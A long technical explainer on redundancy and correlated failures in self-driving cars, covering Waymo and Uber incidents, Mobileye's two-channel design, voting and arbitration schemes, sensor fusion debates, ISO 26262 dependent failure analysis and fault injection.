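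After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its classification changed. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving and went back to two operators. The record of this crash is unusually detailed, but the Volvo results come from simulations, which can't show exactly what the brakes would have done that night.

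On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 64 km/h. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo issued a recall and described this in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) as a defect that could affect 3,791 vehicles.

Adding another sensor to detect the water would not have corrected this decision. A checker could have required the car to stop until it established that the water was shallow enough. The report doesn't mention whether the car had such a rule, so we can't tell whether a checker made the same mistake or had no instruction to intervene.

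The same day, Waymo began using weather information and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. The interim measure depends on weather information and maps to identify the danger before the car gets there, and doesn't require the driving software to make a better decision when it reaches the water.

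Another Waymo recall concerned people directing traffic. Claims Journal reported that a car followed an officer's directions at a junction, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer and a collision followed. An obstruction can hide a person from a camera and a lidar together, but the software could still have kept the officer's last instruction in memory and waited for another. The public description doesn't establish whether the blocked view or the software's response to it mattered more. Waymo completed the update for this problem on 6 November 2026.

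### What low crash rates show

Waymo's overall crash record is strong evidence that shared weaknesses do not make its cars more dangerous than human drivers. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers's report on the November recalls. An earlier peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo researchers found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles. Another study, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

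Waymo helped produce all three results, but the insurance claims provide a useful check because they don't depend on how police or companies classify crashes. The improvement is also too large to be easily explained by small differences in how researchers match the cars with human drivers on similar roads.

The low rate of serious crashes limits how often any kind of failure, including joint failure, can have caused one. If human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance, a 95% reduction leaves two for the self-driving cars. Layers failing together could have caused at most those two.

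But an average doesn't show why the remaining crashes happened. Those two might come from shared blind spots, from one part with no backup or from another driver's mistake. With so few crashes, the averages are also weak evidence about a rare failure that could kill many people or stop many cars at once.

Suppose a fleet has driven 200 million miles without a fatal joint failure. If such failures occur independently at a constant rate, the data are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 67 million miles. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly one person per 80 million miles driven. So this record alone would not prove that joint failures kill people less often than human driving does.

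The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. A power cut, a new software release or the move onto freeways can expose many cars to a weakness that seldom mattered before. The peer-reviewed comparison covered ordinary streets, so it provides little evidence about closed freeway lanes. A fleet with an excellent long-term average can still be unsafe in conditions it has rarely driven in.

Crash rates leave out dangerous events that don't cause a crash. Waymo's filings and the reports about them list at least 24 entries into closed freeway lanes or construction zones in 2026. The company reported no collisions in the autumn events, so they would not add to its crash count, even though California considered the repeated entries an imminent hazard to road workers.

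Waymo's results may not apply to other companies. Zoox's 105 recalled vehicles would take nearly eight years to cover 56.7 million miles if each drove 300 kilometres every day. Tesla's supervised system relies on a human driver, so its crash rate reflects the car and driver together. If that driver prevents most of the system's mistakes, a low rate does not show that the cameras and the degradation detection system would be safe without a driver.

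## Which designs try to keep the layers independent, and what do they cost?

In several of the road incidents, the car had no second layer with its own view of the road to correct the first layer's mistake. Some designs add such a layer, with its own sensors and world model and sometimes its own planner.

### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye's version, True Redundancy, has one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each builds a complete world model from its own data, and Mobileye applies its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules to each separately. In a production car, the camera channel is the primary system and the radar-lidar channel is the backup.

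Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. The camera car has eight long-range cameras, four parking cameras and two of Mobileye's EyeQ5 chips, according to the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*. A car's ability to drive on one channel is good evidence that this channel doesn't need the other's data, but it doesn't show that the two channels fail on different occasions.

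Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, compared the design in Mobileye's 2020 article to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking, "What is the probability that they both crash simultaneously?" The two phones are unlikely to have the same bug, but both lose their connection if the mobile network fails.

Mobileye describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two channels' separate probabilities, which is true only if the channels fail independently. In the experiment by Cao, Jaber and colleagues, a camera detector and a lidar detector missed the same objects more often than they would have if their failures were independent, even at close range. Mobileye's channels are different systems and may do better, but the company's descriptions do not report how correlated their failures are.

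The channels can still share several things. Mobileye compiles a detailed map from data that many cars collect, and an error in the map could mislead both channels. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, slides from a 2024 talk by Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, also describes software that labels recorded drives automatically. Unlike software in a moving car, it can use later images to work out what an earlier one showed. The slides also show a large offline "teacher" network that trains smaller networks for Mobileye's various products. The slides don't specify whether both channels of one car learn from the same labels or teacher. If they do, a gap in the labels could affect both channels.

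The second channel provides no backup for some information. For example, radar and lidar can't correct cameras that misread a red light.

Mobileye also uses different methods within each channel. The camera channel detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by triangulation, which calculates an object's position from several camera views. Recognition might miss an unusual van that doesn't match anything it has learned, while triangulation could still locate the van's surface. Both methods would fail if glare hid the van from the cameras.

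### A vote when there is no majority

When two channels disagree, a third can break the tie if the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether to brake. Many driving decisions have more than two possible answers, so all three channels may disagree. For example, each may place the car's lane in a different position.

Mobileye's design is called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The Primary proposes a lane or trajectory, and the Guardian only checks whether that proposal is valid. The car follows the Primary's proposal if it is valid and otherwise follows one the Fallback has already prepared.

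For a yes-or-no decision, the scheme gives the same result as a two-out-of-three vote. In Mobileye's example, a camera is the Primary, a radar is the Guardian and a lidar is the Fallback. If the camera and radar agree on whether to brake, the car follows them. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which must agree with one of them and so completes a majority.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's theorem extends this to decisions such as lane shape. If each system fails independently with probability at most ε, the combined failure probability is of the order of ε². The reason becomes clear from the four possible cases, if each system fails with probability p:

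| Primary's lane | Guardian's verdict | Car follows | Probability of this case and a wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Approves | Primary | 0 |
| Right | Wrongly rejects | Fallback | p²(1 − p) |
| Wrong | Rejects | Fallback | p²(1 − p) |
| Wrong | Wrongly approves | Primary | p² |

The total is 3p² − 2p³, the same as for two-out-of-three voting. With p = 1 in 10,000, the car follows a wrong lane about 3 times in 100 million.

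Now suppose roadworks have shifted the lanes. The old white lines are still easier to see than the temporary yellow ones, and the Primary, a camera network, follows the white lines. The Guardian compares the proposed lane with a map of the old layout, finds a good match and approves it. The Fallback has used lidar to find the row of cones and drawn the lane correctly, but the car never uses its output.

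If the Guardian approves 30% of the Primary's wrong lanes for reasons like this, the car follows a wrong lane about 3 times in 100,000, a thousand times more often than if the three systems failed independently. A better Fallback would barely change this, because the car uses it only after the Guardian rejects a lane. The failure rate would be about the same if, instead, the Fallback repeated 30% of the Primary's mistakes, or if it were wrong in 30% of the cases where the Guardian rejected a good lane. The designer therefore has to keep all three systems separate.

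### Simpler supervisors

A cheaper option is to pair the main channel with a supervisor that can do much less. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* describes a supervisor designed to bring the car to a safe state, for example by stopping or moving to the side of the road. It uses simple, predictable algorithms so that engineers can establish what it will do.

The paper gives three reasons for not duplicating the main channel. Engineers would still have to prove that a very complex system was safe, and the copies could fail from a common cause. If engineers built the second channel differently to avoid this, the two could disagree, and the car would need a way to decide between them. A simple supervisor makes the safety proof easier, but it has to take over only when necessary. If the supervisor fails, the car has to stop driving because it no longer has a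 backup.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) applies this idea to perception. Its main path uses several AI models and a voter, and its fallback path detects objects from their geometry, without AI. The fallback can therefore detect types of objects that were missing from the training data, if the sensors recorded them clearly enough.

A supervisor's main weakness is its limited response, because stopping the car is not always safe.

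### Switching between complete channels

Daruma, a design by Fu and colleagues, uses several channels that can each continue the journey. If one makes a mistake, another can take over without stopping the car.

Simple voting doesn't suit such channels, because they can give different answers and all be right. If a box is lying in the road, one channel may steer left around it and another right. Both paths are safe, but a comparison of their outputs would find a disagreement. Averaging the two paths would steer the car into the box.

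A majority of channels can also be wrong. In Fu and colleagues' example, a child is crossing the street, and one channel plans to stop while two plan to drive on. One of those two has detected the child but still produces an unsafe plan. With a majority vote on the plans, the car would drive on.

Daruma checks every channel's planned path against every channel's world model, which gives nine combinations for three channels. A path that looks safe in its own channel's world model may lead into a child who appears in another channel's model. Daruma combines these results with ordinary fault checks into a safety score for each channel, then uses the scores to select which channel drives.

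Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, worked out detailed rules for such switching:

1. Prefer the channel that normally drives best, as long as its path is safe.
2. If its path becomes dangerous, switch to another channel with a safe path.
3. If no channel has a safe path and time has almost run out, make an emergency manoeuvre.

The timing of a takeover depends on the last moment when an emergency manoeuvre could still avoid the danger. In one simulated case, the first channel placed a pedestrian far from the road, while the second correctly placed the person close to it. Checking the first channel's path against the second's world model showed that the path would cause a collision, with 1.6 seconds left before emergency braking would be necessary. The settings allowed the second channel to take over at 1.5 seconds, so the system waited a tenth of a second, which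 gave the first channel time to correct itself. When it didn't, the second channel took over and continued the journey.

Hanselaar and colleagues compared this design with others in simulations at 29 to 90 km/h. In the tests below, one or two of the world models failed to include a pedestrian or an oncoming vehicle:

| Design | Collisions when one world model misses the object | Journeys completed in the same test | Collisions when two miss it |
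|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Main channel and a supervisor with its own world model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Two world models, with driving allowed only where both show free space | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| RSS checker using three world models | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Safety Shell with two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Shell with three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The table shows the advantage of a second channel that can keep driving. The supervisor prevented every collision when one world model failed, but it also ended every journey.

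The designs with three world models avoided all collisions in the last column because the researchers always left the third model working, so the results don't measure how often three channels would miss the same object on a road. In another test, one channel missed a pedestrian and the other missed a vehicle. Every design with more than one world model avoided a collision because the channels together detected both.

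Arbitration can therefore take advantage of channels that fail on different occasions, but it can't ensure that they will. Hanselaar and colleagues knew of no method for measuring how different two channels are or how much their unknown weaknesses overlap.

### Three driving systems in the same traffic

Fu and colleagues tested whether driving systems make different mistakes in the same traffic. They used Baidu's Apollo 5.0, Autoware.Auto and comma.ai's driver-assistance system openpilot, all of which had driven real vehicles.

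A script drove a simulated car straight across a junction in clear weather. The researchers repeated the same 11 traffic scenarios for each system, ten with random crossing traffic and one with a vehicle turning left ahead. The systems processed the sensor data but didn't control the car, so every system encountered exactly the same situation. The researchers then compared what each had perceived and predicted with the simulator's record:

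| Mistake | Apollo | Autoware.Auto | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Object that was not there | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong position, direction or size | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong type of object | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong predicted path | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong drivable area | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong position of the car itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Apollo performed best overall, but Autoware.Auto did better in some situations. When a cyclist crossed quickly in front of the car, Apollo detected the bicycle only after it had passed, while Autoware.Auto tracked it from the moment it reached the junction. Switching to Autoware.Auto could have given the car time to brake. In another scenario, Autoware.Auto correctly estimated the size of the vehicle ahead, but Apollo overestimated it, which could have caused sudden braking.

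Apollo also wrongly predicted that an approaching truck would cross the car's path. The case for switching is weaker here because only Apollo displayed its predictions, so the zeros for the other two systems don't mean that they predicted better.

The cyclist case shows that a difference in software alone can help. In this simulation, Apollo's standard setup and Autoware.Auto both detected objects only by lidar. A version of Apollo that combined camera and lidar did no better in the experiment.

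The experiment supports the claim that some driving systems can complement each other, but it doesn't show how much safer switching between them would make a car. Fu and colleagues didn't report how often all three systems failed together, and they never let one take over from another. A real arbiter would also have to work out, without the simulator's record, that Autoware.Auto was right about the cyclist. The three systems were designed for different tasks: Apollo for city streets, Autoware.Auto for parking and openpilot for motorways. Fu and colleagues warn that adding a poor channel can make the whole system worse.

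### A learned driver beside a conventional one

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) find in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that end-to-end learning is becoming a dominant commercial strategy. An end-to-end network is difficult to verify, so some developers now run conventional driving software beside it in the same car.

NVIDIA pairs Alpamayo, an end-to-end model that combines vision, language and driving actions, with a safety-certified perception and planning system. According to NVIDIA's announcement, the learned model does most of the driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and the conventional system adds redundancy and safety limits.

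RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the car chose whichever of the two systems' paths was safer and more comfortable. An NVIDIA executive said the learned model usually produced that path.

The conventional system has two advantages over a checker that relies on the planner's world model. It has its own perception, so it could detect a pedestrian Alpamayo missed. It also has explicit rules, which could stop the car at a red light even if the learned model had picked up bad habits from human drivers.

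But the two systems still share hardware, software and development tools. In the demonstration, both ran on one Orin chip in a car without lidar, so glare or a chip failure could affect both. According to Turing Post, they also use the same operating system, sensor software and computing libraries. NVIDIA offers one set of tools for training, simulation and use in the car (NVIDIA, 2026). If both systems train on the same drives or pass the same incomplete simulation, both can fail to handle the same situations. Both also depend on the software that chooses between them, which could mistakenly reject the only safe path.

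Carmakers can reduce some of this sharing. Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that they can pair NVIDIA's Hyperion computers and sensors with either NVIDIA's driving software or their own. A carmaker could in principle run NVIDIA's software in one channel and its own in the other, but both channels would still share the hardware. None of the European projects in Potter's October 2026 report was running as a full commercial service.

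Other designs separate the layers less. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) adds five safety rules to a learned driver. If a proposed command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the closest command that satisfies all five. But the guard gets its information about the scene from the same run of the network that produced the command. If that run contains no sign of a pedestrian, the guard has no basis for intervening to protect them.

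Mobileye uses a learned driver as a redundant component. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz describe an extra output of their perception network that produces driving commands directly. They consider it acceptable in that role with a short average time between failures, but not as the main driver.

### Early fusion, cameras alone or separate channels?

Developers disagree about which sensors a car needs and whether to combine their data. The main positions are early fusion (used by Waymo), cameras alone (used by Tesla), and separate channels.

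Early fusion combines data from all the sensors in one network before detecting objects. Its main advantage is that it can combine weak clues. Suppose a pedestrian is present in one of every 100 similar patches of dark road. A faint outline in the camera image and a few weak lidar echoes are each 20 times as likely when someone is there as when no one is. If the clues are independent, either one alone raises the probability of a pedestrian to about 17%, and both together raise it to 80%. With a 50% threshold for reporting a pedestrian, a fused system would report this one, but two separate channels would both miss it.

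Waymo's low crash rate is the best practical evidence that a fused system can be very safe. Waymo also has good maps, other backups and long experience, so the crash rate doesn't show how much fusion contributes.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz argue that one large network may learn to rely on whichever sensors are easiest to use. They illustrate this with a simple mathematical model in which every sensor has a small probability of giving the wrong answer. The radar and lidar answers are easy to learn, but the camera's is harder because it depends on a product of three numbers.

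If a developer trains each sensor's system separately and takes a majority vote, the error falls to the order of ε². A network trained on all the data together stays at an error of about ε for a time of T/ε, where T is the time it takes to learn the camera's answer alone. If ε is 1 in 1,000, that is 1,000 times T. The joint network quickly learns to use radar and lidar, which give the right answer in nearly every example, so it then gains little from learning the camera's harder answer.

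The model explains a real risk. Some of the networks in the sensor experiments relied so heavily on one sensor that the others couldn't make up for its loss. But the model assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, as designers of separate channels hope they will be. Developers can also reduce reliance on one sensor by training each sensor's part of the network before joining the parts, or by hiding one sensor's data during training. Shortcut learning is therefore a better argument for careful training than for rejecting early fusion.

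One argument for using only cameras is that they are cheap, so a company can put them in millions of cars and learn from far more driving. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has also argued that lidar and radar can reduce safety, because the software has to choose between sensors when they disagree. Mobileye, a competitor, has a development car that drives on cameras alone, which is some of the best evidence that cameras can be enough for driving.

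Driving well in ordinary conditions doesn't show that a car can handle glare or fog, the conditions at issue in the US investigation of Tesla's system. Removing the radar doesn't correct the camera's mistakes, and it leaves the car with nothing to reveal them. It does make the software's task easier by eliminating conflicts between the two sensors, and it prevents the needless braking that false radar detections can cause.

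Mobileye also doubts that more data alone will make a camera-only system safe enough. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cite a public tracker of Tesla's version 12.5 software, which they read as showing only incremental progress. That evidence is now weak because Tesla has since released versions 13 and 14.

Separate channels keep an error in one sensor's data or network out of the other's world model. If one channel fails completely, the other can still drive. But each channel decides without the other's weak evidence, so both may miss a pedestrian whom a fused system would detect. Mobileye has an interest in this dispute because it sells the design, and it hasn't published joint failure rates that could settle it.

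The evidence for adding a second type of sensor is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of combining sensors. A car could use both a fused system for normal driving and a separate radar-lidar channel that can brake in an emergency. The separate channel would need its own copy of the sensor data and its own detector to avoid inheriting the fused system's mistakes.

### False alarms and interrupted journeys

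If either of two channels can brake, the car makes nearly twice as many needless stops as it would with one channel. Suppose each channel brakes needlessly once every 10,000 kilometres. In a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 300 kilometres a day, adding the second channel raises the number of needless stops from 120 a day to nearly 240.

Requiring both channels to agree would remove most of these stops, but either channel could then prevent the car from braking for a real pedestrian. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes two-out-of-three voting as a common compromise, in which a mistake by one sensor can neither cause needless braking nor prevent necessary braking. They developed the framework for BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Their introductory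 example assumes that camera, lidar and radar fail independently.

Switching between complete channels can make false alarms less disruptive. In Hanselaar and colleagues' simulations, a false detection of a pedestrian in the lane made the supervisor design brake at 8 metres per second squared and end the journey. With the Safety Shell, peak braking averaged 0.2 metres per second squared, and the car completed every journey. It could continue despite the second channel's false detection because the system could look for a path that was safe in every world model.

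Redundancy can also make a car unavailable more often. If each of two channels is unavailable 1% of the time and the car needs both, it is unable to drive about 2% of the time. If either channel is enough, the figure falls to 0.01%, provided the channels fail independently. Shashua sees an advantage in separate channels because the car can continue after one fails. But the car then drives without that backup until a workshop repairs the failed channel.

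### Computers and maintenance

Running several channels takes a lot of computing power. With n channels, Daruma or the Safety Shell must check n² combinations of path and world model, so adding a fourth channel raises the number from 9 to 16. Each channel also needs its own perception and planning software.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz note that each of Mobileye's subsystems has to be very efficient because the car runs more than one. They estimate that the image-processing part of a standard perception network would need about 100 trillion operations a second, while Mobileye's EyeQ6 High chip performs 34 trillion. They therefore redesigned the network so that most parts of an image exchange information through a small number of links, which made it about 100 times faster.

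Maintenance also costs more, because the company has to update, test and repair two systems. When one changes, engineers have to check that the arbiter still chooses correctly between them. Mobileye ran a separate development fleet for each channel.

Sharing tools and hardware reduces these costs. One labelling system or teacher network can support many products, and one computer can run both channels. But anything the channels share can cause both to fail, so a company under pressure to cut costs may gradually make its channels less independent.

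These designs can't easily avoid a shared arbiter. Engineers can keep it much simpler than a driving channel and verify it more thoroughly, but if it still has a serious flaw, the car may follow the wrong channel even when another has found a safe path.

### Matching redundancy to the operational design domain

Ferreira and Fallahi propose that designers base the amount of redundancy in a car on where and when it will drive. A car that stays on sunny city streets may need less than one that also drives in fog.

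One design method starts by listing the capabilities that the car needs in each condition, such as measuring the speed of objects ahead at night. It then defines what the car must still be able to do after each possible fault. A car that has to continue its journey after losing a lidar needs more working sensors than one that only has to stop safely. The method rejects any design that can't meet these requirements in every direction around the car. It compares costs only among the remaining designs, so a low price can't make up for inadequate safety.

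Ferreira and Fallahi tried this on a hypothetical car with 18 parts, including eight sensors. The original design failed the safety check in six cases. The largest shortfall was in measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after a radar failure. The design passed if the car only had to stop safely after a failure of its cameras, lidars or radars.

Even then, the rear camera was the only part they could remove on its own, and they found no pair they could remove together. Moving and combining parts worked better. The cheapest acceptable design transferred some of the rear lidar's work to the front lidar and removed the rear one, which lowered lifetime cost by 5.55%. Across 5,000 sets of cost assumptions, this design always saved money, but the smallest saving was 0.75%.

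Ferreira and Fallahi made up the sensor scores and costs to demonstrate the method, so these savings are not forecasts. They also left out the costs of a car stopping more often, including towing, interrupted journeys and time out of service. Leaving these out favours designs that stop after a fault, and the omitted costs could easily exceed a saving of 5.55%.

Before removing a sensor, a manufacturer using this method would also need to know how often the remaining sensors fail together. In the method's fog example, the object-detection scores are about 0.34 for a camera, 0.54 for a lidar and 0.68 for a radar. The combined score is 1 − (0.66 × 0.46 × 0.32), or about 0.90. The same formula gives the probability that at least one of three independent sensors works, but Ferreira and Fallahi stress that their score is not a probability and that designers must model correlated failures separately.

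## How do engineers look for shared causes before release?

ISO 26262 calls for a dependent failure analysis, a systematic search of the design for anything that could make supposedly independent parts fail together. Developers can also deliberately disturb the sensors or software and search recorded drives for moments when the channels disagreed.

### A dependent failure analysis, step by step

Suppose a car has a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel. Each has its own computer, neural network and planner, but both use the same high-definition map, and one offline model labelled the training data for both. The safety requirement is that the car must not hit a stationary vehicle in its lane.

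Engineers first list the pairs of parts that have to be independent for the car to meet this requirement:

- the two perception networks
- the two planners
- the two computers, with their power supplies
- each channel and the arbiter that chooses between them

For each pair, they then look for coupling factors, the routes by which one cause can reach both parts. ISO 26262 requires manufacturers to consider seven, which Julitz and colleagues list. In this hypothetical car, the search might find these links:

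| Coupling factor | Link between the two channels | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | Both use the same map and the same measurement of the car's speed | Never let the map overrule a detected object; measure speed in a second way |
| Shared resources | One cooling circuit serves both computers | Fit a second circuit, or show that the car can stop before both overheat |
| Communication | Both send braking requests over the same network | Give each channel its own connection to the brakes |
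| Interfaces | A diagnostic connection lets one computer overwrite the other's memory | Block it while the car is driving |
| Identical components | Both computers use the same type of chip | Buy one of them from another supplier |
| Systematic coupling | One model labelled both sets of training data | Label one set with a different model, and check samples by hand |
| Insufficient environmental immunity | Neither computer tolerates strong electromagnetic interference | Shield both and test them together |

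Engineers can remove a shared dependency, weaken it, or justify keeping it with evidence that it can't make both channels fail. A second cooling circuit is simple to add, but the shared map and labelling model are harder to deal with.

Whether the shared map matters depends on the safety requirement. If the software treats everything beyond the mapped kerb as roadside clutter, a misplaced kerb can make both channels ignore a stationary van. A rule against discarding detected objects because of map data would prevent this. The same rule does nothing for a requirement to stay out of closed lanes if both channels get closure information only from the map. Engineers therefore have to repeat the analysis for each requirement.

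The design that Werling and colleagues use to explain BMW's safety framework may have a similar link between channels. The camera, lidar and radar channels each check whether a stopped vehicle is in the car's lane. The lane's position comes from camera, map and GPS data. If all three channels use the same lane estimate and it is a metre off, they could all wrongly place the vehicle outside the lane. To keep the example simple, Werling and colleagues leave out errors in the lane estimate, but a full analysis would have to include them.

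The labelling model is an example of systematic coupling, in which a shared development process or tool introduces the same mistake into both parts. Werling and colleagues recommend training each channel on separate road data and checking the training and evaluation tools for errors. Separate recordings would not be enough in the car above, because the same model would label both sets.

Even separate data and labels would not make the channels independent. The networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained on separate images still tended to fail together. Engineers can therefore correctly record in an analysis that they have removed a link between channels, even though much of the correlation remains.

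### Splitting a safety requirement between channels

ISO 26262 gives each safety requirement an integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D. Higher levels require more rigorous development and testing, which costs more. A manufacturer may be able to split a requirement between redundant parts and develop each to a lower level. For example, two ASIL B parts can together meet an ASIL D requirement.

The standard requires the parts to be "sufficiently independent" and each part to meet the original requirement by itself. The dependent failure analysis provides the evidence for independence. If the analysis misses a link between the parts, the manufacturer may have developed both less rigorously because it relied on a backup that fails at the same time.

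An example from Werling and colleagues shows how much depends on independence. In a traffic jam, a car comes across a vehicle partly blocking its lane about once every 50 hours. If the system doesn't react, the car always hits the vehicle, and one collision in ten causes a severe injury. The manufacturer allows one such injury in a billion hours from this scenario. If p is the probability that the system fails to react, then:

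(1/50) × p × (1/10) = 1/1,000,000,000

This gives p = 1 in 2 million, far beyond what a single perception system can reliably achieve. Werling and colleagues therefore divide the task among the camera, lidar and radar channels, and the car brakes if at least two of them send a braking signal.

If the channels fail independently, each is allowed to miss the vehicle about once in 2,450 encounters. But if 10% of each channel's failures have a cause common to all three, as in the beta-factor model, each is allowed to miss it only about once in 200,000, which is about 80 times stricter. The scenario's figures are illustrative, but any similar calculation would be just as sensitive to a common cause.

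Each part must also meet the requirement by itself, but no channel can fully meet a requirement to avoid the collision, because no perception system is certain to detect every vehicle. Werling and colleagues conclude that each of their three channels must keep the original level, ASIL B, even though the vote stops an error in one channel from affecting the car. They suggest that a revised standard could allow a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact.

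That would make redundant designs cheaper, but engineers would need a reliable estimate of how often the channels fail together. Until manufacturers can supply one, keeping each channel at the original level is safer.

### Why the method doesn't settle functional insufficiencies

Dependent failure analysis works best for faults because engineers can trace them through the design. They can follow a power cable to both computers or find the same library in both programs. But two channels that share no parts can still miss the same object because it is hard for both to detect.

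According to Werling and colleagues, technical measures can often prevent a hardware or software fault from affecting both channels. For performance limits, they say, using different types of sensor can reduce the effect of a common cause but can't eliminate it. For example, radar and lidar software both sometimes struggle to separate a stationary object from the background, so both may miss a stopped car.

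The same problem can affect a fallback. In another example, a car loses control of its steering on a slippery road, and the fallback is to brake to a stop. But the slippery road also lengthens the braking distance, so the car may hit something before it stops. A diagram of the electronics would not show this link, because the road is not part of the electronics.

ISO 26262 also assumes that the car's specification is safe. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down for them, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction under the standard. Two channels built to that specification could both allow this, and engineers analyzing faults would have no reason to report it.

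BMW's framework includes a dependent performance analysis. For each dangerous scenario, engineers list the conditions that might affect each sensor channel, such as rain, speed or the angle of a stopped car. They measure the effects on a test track, then draw a graph with arrows from each condition to everything it affects. Rain, for example, shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop. Engineers who treated these two effects as unrelated would underestimate the risk.

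The choice of tests affects which conditions engineers find to matter. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data on the distance at which a sensor detects a stopped car. A team that changes one condition at a time, and tests the car's angle only at low speed, finds that the angle has no significant effect. Testing all 16 combinations of four conditions shows that the angle matters a great deal at high speed. This takes 96 runs, four fewer than changing one condition at a time.

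Werling and colleagues also recommend keeping a weak influence in the analysis if it affects several redundant channels. For example, an engineer who studied each channel separately might dismiss light rain because it changes each result only slightly. But because those small effects occur at the same time, they can raise the joint failure rate more than a strong influence on one channel.

This analysis addresses functional insufficiencies much better than a list of shared parts does. Experts still have to think of the right conditions and have enough data to measure them, so an object that nobody has thought of will not appear in the graph.

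### What standards and laws add

Most of the documents that deal with shared causes are voluntary, although a carmaker can make them binding on suppliers through a contract:

| Document | Status | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Voluntary | Dependent failure analysis and the conditions for splitting a requirement |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | A search for conditions that expose functional insufficiencies, before and after release |
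| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Guidance on machine learning, including training data and development tools |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | A safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is acceptably safe |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding in countries that apply it | Approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, including monitoring in use |

Of the standards, ISO 21448 is the most relevant to a scene that is hard for both channels. For cars that drive without constant human supervision, it suggests deriving performance targets for the car's parts from an acceptable risk for the whole car. Werling and colleagues criticise it for being vague about how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the data and tools that can leave two networks with the same gap, but it assumes someone has already set the performance targets.

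In March 2025, Werling and colleagues judged that existing standards alone couldn't show that self-driving cars were safe. They also warned that gaps between the standards could leave responsibility for some faults unassigned, including synergistic faults such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture.

UL 4600 requires a developer whose safety case relies on two independent channels to support the claim of independence with evidence. This can draw attention to data or maps that the channels share, but how well it works depends on how critically reviewers examine the argument.

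The monitoring required by the UN regulation can reveal common causes that engineers missed. Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock to examine every minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop after a problem, in a fleet. A cluster of these manoeuvres on one stretch of road suggests that something there affects many cars, so the manufacturer switches the system off on that stretch.

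In the United States, binding measures such as recalls and California's suspension of Cruise's permits came after problems appeared on the road. These measures can stop a failure from recurring, but the manufacturer still has to look for shared causes before the first incident.

### Fault injection

In fault injection, engineers deliberately introduce an error and observe how the system responds. They can use this to test whether a link they dismissed in their analysis on paper is harmless.

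Possenti and colleagues released a toolkit with 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar) that alter recorded sensor data and cover all five categories of their fault taxonomy. An engineer chooses the fault, the frames it affects and, for most faults, one of four severity levels. The toolkit produces the altered recording and a log that lists the fault, its severity and the affected part of the sensor for each frame.

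The log records only what the toolkit changed, so to find joint failures, the engineer has to run both channels on the altered data and record which pedestrians each one misses. Suppose that, in simulated fog, the camera channel misses 200 of 1,000 pedestrians and the lidar channel misses 150. If the misses were independent within the fog, both channels would miss about 30 of the same pedestrians. If they miss 90 of the same pedestrians, something besides the fog, such as distance, is also linking their failures.

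The timing of the faults matters too. The toolkit processes each sensor's recording separately and adds at most one fault to a frame. If an engineer independently picks a random 1% of frames in each of two recordings, both sensors will have a fault at once in only about 1 frame in 10,000. The engineer would then be assuming the independence that the test was supposed to check. To simulate fog properly, the engineer has to add it to both recordings at the same moments and the same density.

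Matching the density is difficult because Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated the severity levels against real degraded sensors. They illustrated the faults on single frames and did not test any detectors, so the toolkit has not yet shown how often two channels fail together.

Wang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction in their study of Autoware. They started with a perception failure and replaced wrong outputs with correct ones to find the cause. Their method works in four steps:

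1. Record the output of every module between the sensors and the final list of objects.
2. Mark the modules that missed an object, invented one, misclassified it or gave it the wrong position or size.
3. Replace a suspect module's output with the correct answer and run the scene again.
4. If the final error disappears, treat that module as part of the cause.

The search begins where branches merge, so one test can rule out a whole branch. On seven groups of real faults that developers had reported, the method scored about 95% on average at identifying the complete chain of faulty modules, with points lost for missing a faulty module or flagging a working one. Diagnosing each failure took about three reruns and less than five minutes.

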